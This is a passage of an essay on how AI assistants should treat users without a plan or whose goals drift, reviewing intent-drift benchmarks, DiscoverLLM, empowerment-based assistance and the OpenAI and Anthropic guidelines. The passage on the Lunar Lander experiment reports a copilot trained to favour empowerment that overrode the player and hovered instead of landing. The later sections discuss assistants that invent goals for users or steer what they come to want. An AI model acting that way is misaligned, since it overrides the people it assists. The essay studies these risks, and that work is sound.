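Research on changing goals mostly concerns people who had a goal from the start. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as programming and database queries. The models fully completed 58–64% of tasks when given the whole task at once, but only 18–26% when users replaced and withdrew many of their requirements along the way. Conversation length alone didn't explain the drop. The average score was 0.47 when requirements changed, 0.73 in conversations with just as many turns but no changes, and 0.78 when the whole task was given at once.

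Assistants can have trouble even with changes of goal that users announce. In *AgentChangeBench*, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of goal changes on one set of airline tasks, but Google's Gemini recovered from only 48.6%, often because it continued with the old plan for several turns. Both models are now old. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) considers a harder case in which the assistant's reply changes what the user wants and the user doesn't say so. That could easily happen to the man with the atlas if an answer made the walk sound attractive.

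Some definitions of intent drift would exclude his change of mind. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) counts intent as having drifted only if the user withdraws or replaces an earlier commitment. This is sensible for a program that writes database queries, since it must identify which conditions to remove. But the man had no commitments to withdraw or replace, so his move from no plan to a plan would not count as drift.

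An assistant that estimates probabilities can make a similar mistake by treating his earlier idle questions as strong evidence about what he wants now. Suppose he asks five questions like the one about the Diomede Islands, each five times as likely from someone with no further goal. The chance that he has a plan falls from 0.46 to less than one in a thousand. Then he asks which boots would survive a thousand kilometres, and whether he can get a Russian visa for a journey on foot. Even if each of these questions is ten times as likely from someone with a plan, the probability rises only to about 0.03.

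The assistant can correct for this by allowing for the chance that he forms a plan between messages. If it assumes a 5% chance each time, the probability that he has a plan is about 0.40 after the question about boots and 0.88 after the one about visas. By the thresholds above, it should answer the first question plainly and start helping with the journey at the second. These numbers are also invented, and a full model would also include the chance that he abandons the plan, but the example shows why an assistant should keep updating its estimate instead of deciding once what kind of conversation it is in.

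The assistant also needs to know which earlier messages matter to the new plan. Zhang and colleagues improved one model's average score from 0.37 to 0.47 by having a separate program keep a list of the user's current requirements. For the man with the atlas, that list should start almost empty. He asked about ferries on Lake Baikal because he was curious, so the assistant shouldn't put a lake crossing on his route unless he says he wants one.

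## What should an assistant do when there is no plan to serve?

If an assistant decides that the man with the map probably has no plan, it still has to reply to him. The planning picture offers little guidance, because there is no next step to supply and no obstacle to remove. The assistant could answer his question and stop, help him discover something he wants, or try to expand what he can do, whatever he wants. A defender of the planning picture might instead apply it only to requests that show signs of a plan.

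### Answering the question and stopping

The simplest policy is to assume the user wants only the answer. If the route from Lisbon to Vladivostok is about 14,000 kilometres, someone who walks 25 kilometres a day and rests one day a week will need about 21 and a half months. The assistant tells the man this and doesn't offer to plan the trip.

This may sound like doing the minimum, and it raises the question of what could make one correct reply better than another if nothing further depends on it. Truth still matters. A person who walked day and night at five kilometres an hour would arrive in under four months, but that figure would mislead anyone picturing a real traveller, so the assistant should state its assumptions. A reply can also be more interesting. The man asked because he had noticed the two cities on a map, so he may like to know that the shortest line between them covers almost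 exactly a quarter of the Earth's circumference. A good reply also suits his knowledge and mood, since a geographer may find that fact obvious and someone feeling silly may prefer a joke about shoes.

Adding an interesting fact also involves a guess about the user. If the guess is wrong, though, he has only read a dull sentence, and the assistant hasn't assumed he has a project. An assistant can decide whether to add something by asking whether it would be worth reading for a person who will never use it. The fact about a quarter of the Earth passes this test, but advice to apply early for a Russian visa probably doesn't.

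A truthful answer can spoil the mood of a conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, discusses a user who asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers the reply that some people believe in her and some don't, and that what matters is the special feeling of finding a surprise in the morning. It considers a flat "no" a mistake because the user might be "tinkering" or a parent with a child listening. The preferred reply isn't obviously right, since an adult who sincerely wanted to know would learn nothing from it. But OpenAI can rank the two replies without assuming that the user has a plan.

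Answering the question and stopping works best for people like the man with the map. The main difficulty is that the walker, who sends the same words, gets no warning about visas. Stating the assumptions helps a little. If the assistant says that its figure is for present-day roads and leaves out delays at borders, the walker knows what to ask next, the novelist can see that she needs a different figure, and the man has only a dozen extra words to read. OpenAI recommends something similar when a user's intent is unclear: a "robust answer" or a safe guess that states its assumptions. Stating assumptions won't help someone like the tenant with the Friday deadline, who doesn't know there is anything more to ask.

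### Helping users discover what they want

Some people without a plan are still working out what they want, and an assistant might help them do that. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. He dislikes the first draft but can't say why, so asking him what tone he would like doesn't help. He realizes that he wants to reveal something personal with restraint only after he sees one version that is too emotional and another that is too distant.

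To train assistants for such users, the researchers built a simulated user whose intentions form a tree, with vague ones at the top and specific ones below. For example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat". The simulated user starts aware of only a few vague intentions and can't ask for any others. It becomes aware of a more specific intention when the assistant asks about that intention directly or shows a draft that satisfies it. Seeing enough options that nearly satisfy an intention also moves the simulated user one stage towards awareness of it, since people often find out what they want by seeing options they reject.

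The assistant earns a reward for each reply:

R = (number of newly discovered intentions) − (penalty for length)

The penalty applies only to replies over a certain length and never exceeds one, so discovering a single intention always offsets it. The researchers sample several replies at each turn, rank them by reward, and fine-tune a model on the best conversations. Some versions also learn from pairs of better and worse replies, and one also optimizes the reward directly.

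The results in simulation were mostly good. In creative writing, the most fully trained version of one small model, Qwen3-8B, uncovered 45.2% of the simulated users' intentions in five turns. The original model uncovered 35.2%, or 39.0% when instructed to help users explore. (These percentages leave out intentions that every model uncovered or that none did.) The trained version also wrote about a third less than the instructed one. But in technical writing, training a version of Llama brought no improvement (49.0% against 49.1%). CollabLLM, the earlier assistant trained on users with hidden but fully formed goals, did slightly worse in creative writing than the untrained model it was built from. It mostly asked clarifying questions, which these simulated users couldn't answer.

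There is less evidence from real people. Seventy-five participants each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three assistants. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated their satisfaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. But the DiscoverLLM group reached high ratings earlier in the conversation and tended to finish sooner. Some of them said the assistant had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

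This approach suits people who want to make something but don't yet know what it should be like. It might also suit someone with an unclear aim, such as the student who is trying to learn to love music. Its main difficulty, which the researchers raise themselves, is that their model assumes users have at least a general direction. In practice, they write, users may start with none and form their intentions entirely through the interaction, which gives the assistant "greater influence over what intents form".

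The simulator can't represent that influence. The simulated user ignores any suggestion outside the tree, so in training an assistant can offer a dozen directions without ever making anyone want something new. At worst, it gets a penalty for length. Real people are more suggestible, as the earlier experiment with AI-written New Year's goals indicates. The simulated user also never abandons an intention. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption against their 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four, but those conversations were about writing tasks that took 15 minutes on average. Someone who lets an assistant talk her into a long journey has much more time to change her mind.

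Suppose the man with the map asks an assistant trained in this way how long the walk would take. Once he has his answer, he has no undiscovered intentions, so the first part of the reward is zero whatever the assistant writes, and a short reply that stops there would score as well as any other. The formula therefore works for him, but the simulated users in training are unlike him. The researchers built each tree by starting from a finished story, article or drawing, having a language model list everything the work satisfied, and then making the list vaguer. Every simulated user therefore starts with something specific left to discover, and an assistant trained on them will learn to respond to him as if he did too. It might offer him a choice between a pilgrimage, a charity walk and a journey by train. If he picked the train, he would seem to have discovered something he had wanted all along.

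### Increasing what the user can do

An assistant might also help somebody without forming a view of what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, imagine a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the other end, but it would have to know where she is going. It could also clear the hallway and let her go wherever she likes.

They measure this second kind of help by *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory that represents how much control someone has over what happens next. The empowerment of a situation s is

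E(s) = max [ H(S | s) − H(S | A, s) ]

where A is a series of actions the person could take, S is the situation she ends up in, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. The first term is large when many different outcomes are possible. The second is large when the outcome remains uncertain even after she has chosen what to do, so subtracting it leaves only the variety that she controls. A slot machine has many outcomes, but pulling the lever doesn't select one, so it gives her no empowerment. If chance plays no part, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of distinguishable situations she can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides can reach only one and has zero bits of empowerment, while someone who can reach eight has three.

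Counting distinguishable situations prevents some pointless help. In one of Du and colleagues' illustrations, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to fit through, and two of the others lead to the same place. The robot gains nothing by opening all four, because two are enough to let her reach everywhere she can go. In training, the robot receives its ordinary reward, such as for avoiding collisions, plus the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight.

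In the first experiment, a simulated person was heading for a goal on a grid, with blocks on all four sides of her. An assistant that could move the blocks either tried to infer her goal or increased her empowerment. The results over 100 trials were as follows.

| Assistant's method | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
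| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increase her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was faster when it had a short list of goals that included the right one. When the list left out the right goal, the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the square she was heading for. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and both of them were stuck. This is an example of the problem with Bayes' rule described earlier, in which a system can't recover if the right answer isn't on its list.

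In the second experiment, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. An automatic copilot shared the controls but wasn't given the flags' location. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also rewarded for a rough measure of empowerment. The second copilot had learned to keep the craft slow and stable, which made it easier to steer. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have given up the craft's freedom to move.

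Later work made the method more practical. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, trains assistants to increase how much the human's actions influence situations the human may want to reach, rather than all possible situations. It tests them in harder grids and in the cooking game *Overcooked*.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) then applied the idea to text, with an assistant that completes a programmer's code. They reasoned that programmers have little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write that part and hand back control where a choice begins. To prepare the training data, they cut a program off at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the continuation is. They keep the longest stretch after the cut whose combined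 probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first two together have a probability of about 0.86, and all three about 0.43. With a threshold of 0.8, roughly the one used in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to write two pieces and stop.

This nearly tripled a simulated programmer's success rate compared with a more conventional training method. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted a slightly larger share of them, though still only 8%. Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming problems, but they expect the method to help with writing too.

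Empowerment works best when the assistant can't tell which of many goals a person has. The man with the map isn't quite in that situation. The simulated person on the grid was always heading somewhere, the players wanted to land, and the programmers had a problem to solve, so these experiments show that an assistant can help with an *unknown* goal. If someone were standing in the middle of the grid with nowhere to go, the assistant would still clear away the blocks, which might be harmless but is hard to call help.

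It is also unclear what the measure would count in a conversation, which has no obvious equivalent of a lander's position or the program text that a programmer's next keystroke changes. The man can type any message he likes after any reply, so counting the messages open to him wouldn't distinguish a good reply from a bad one. Counting what he can do in the world afterwards would be more relevant, but nobody has a list of those things, and most of them don't interest him. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies empowerment to language models, but it measures the model's control over its surroundings, rather than the user's control.

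Teaching may be the nearest thing to empowerment in conversation. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support people's agency, connects learning with empowerment because what people learn can help them shape their future. Its learning tests pair a question, for example about statistics, with a request to guide the user without stating the answer. An assistant could teach the man to divide a distance by a daily pace, so that he could estimate how long any walk would take. But the simulated students in those tests asked for guidance, while he asked for the figure, so making him work it out would treat his idle question as homework.

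How the assistant treats the man therefore depends on which version of the idea it follows. If it tried to keep all his options open, it might behave like the hovering copilot and offer him six directions for the conversation without ever quite giving him a number. It would do better to follow Ellis and colleagues' rule and give him the figure, which is the predictable part of the reply, then stop, because what comes next depends on him. This extrapolates from code, and it relies on what most people do next. If nearly everyone who asked about the walk went on to ask about visas, an assistant following the same rule would also supply the visa information.

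### Looking for plans only where there are signs of one

A defender of the planning picture can narrow its scope and say that an assistant should treat a request as a step in a plan only if it has evidence that this user has one, such as a deadline or a series of questions comparing tents. Horvitz's rule can determine how strong that evidence has to be. The restricted view reverses the rule of thumb in Ferguson and Allen's office assistant, which was to use the collaborative reading whenever possible. Some proposals already cover only certain settings, like the graph of workers' goals, which is limited to knowledge work.

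The view works well where evidence is plentiful, as in a code editor or a conversation where the walker has attached her spreadsheet of daily stages. Its main difficulty is that people with plans often leave no evidence of them, as the walker did on the bus, so an assistant that waits for evidence will miss many plans, most of them from people who write short messages.

The restricted view is a good reply to the charge of over-attribution, though it concedes part of the objection from curiosity by giving up premise 1, that every request is a step in a plan. Its defender can then accept premise 2, that many requests serve no plan. Premise 3 no longer follows, because an assistant that needs evidence of a plan before acting on one won't assume that everybody has goals. This doesn't conflict with Bratman, who never claimed that each question a person asks is a means to something.

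But the planning picture was supposed to explain what an assistant should serve. The restricted view implies only that the man with the map has no plan to serve. It can't explain why a figure with an interesting comparison would be better than a bare figure or a lecture on Siberian geology. That explanation has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the account of a good answer given above, in terms of truth, interest and fit. So on the restricted view, the planning picture is incomplete, and we need another view to cover the remaining requests.

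A defender can point out that a person's plans still limit what counts as a good reply to an idle request. Suppose the man on the platform has four minutes before his train leaves. His question about walking along the line doesn't serve his plan to catch the train, but a good reply shouldn't make him miss it. In Bratman's terms, the plan filters out a long reply even though it gives the question no purpose. The defender is right, and the objection tends to overlook this use of plans. But the assistant can use the plan only if it knows about the train, and the plan rules out some replies without showing what would make a reply good.

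### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Companies that build assistants have had to decide how far a model should look beyond the wording of a request. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction and the user's "plausible implicit goals and preferences". OpenAI also asks for "big-picture thinking" about the user's long-term goals. But the assistant must never pursue goals on its own in ways that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, it may advise a user about a difficult situation with a peer, but it mustn't message the peer itself.

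OpenAI thus lets an inferred goal influence advice but not justify independent action. This makes sense, because a user can ignore bad advice more easily than undo a sent message. But the prohibition doesn't cover the man's unwanted list of border crossings, which is only advice. Two other instructions fit his case better. The assistant shouldn't make "strong assumptions about user goals", and it should generally assume that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. The average person who asks about walking to Vladivostok isn't going to do it, so this default, though rough, gives the right result for him.

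Another default could work against him. When the assistant can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI tells it to lean towards assuming the earlier context is still relevant. If he asked about boots for a weekend in the hills and then idly asked about Lisbon, the assistant might connect the two and recommend boots for the longer walk.

OpenAI has since replaced this text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its October 2026 announcement of the current version, argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend. Context could show that someone is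 just spending an idle evening with an atlas, but it could also lead the model to infer a project he doesn't have. Newsroom America also reports that the new version describes faithfulness to human intent as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", which sounds rather like helping with plans. A separate value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is close to empowerment without the mathematics, and the word "understand" can cover people who are only curious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the older wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking.

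Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. The man with the map has an immediate wish, to know how long the walk would take. He also has unstated standards, for instance that the reply should be in the language he wrote in and shouldn't assume he can walk across water. But he has no underlying goal for Claude to find, and the warning against reading instructions too liberally would count against inventing one.

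For open-ended conversation, OpenAI stresses intellectual freedom, including the freedom to discuss ideas, and tells the assistant not to refuse a request unless its rules require it. This protects the curious archer, who shouldn't have to give a purpose to get an answer. Anthropic is more concerned with why people keep talking to the assistant. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people return because they get real value from it and not out of compulsion.

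Both companies would presumably want the man to get his figure. An assistant could still cite either text to justify asking him afterwards when he hopes to set off, because the question is polite, easy to ignore and might uncover an underlying goal. The assistant would first have to consider that he might not have a goal before it could see that it should leave the question out.
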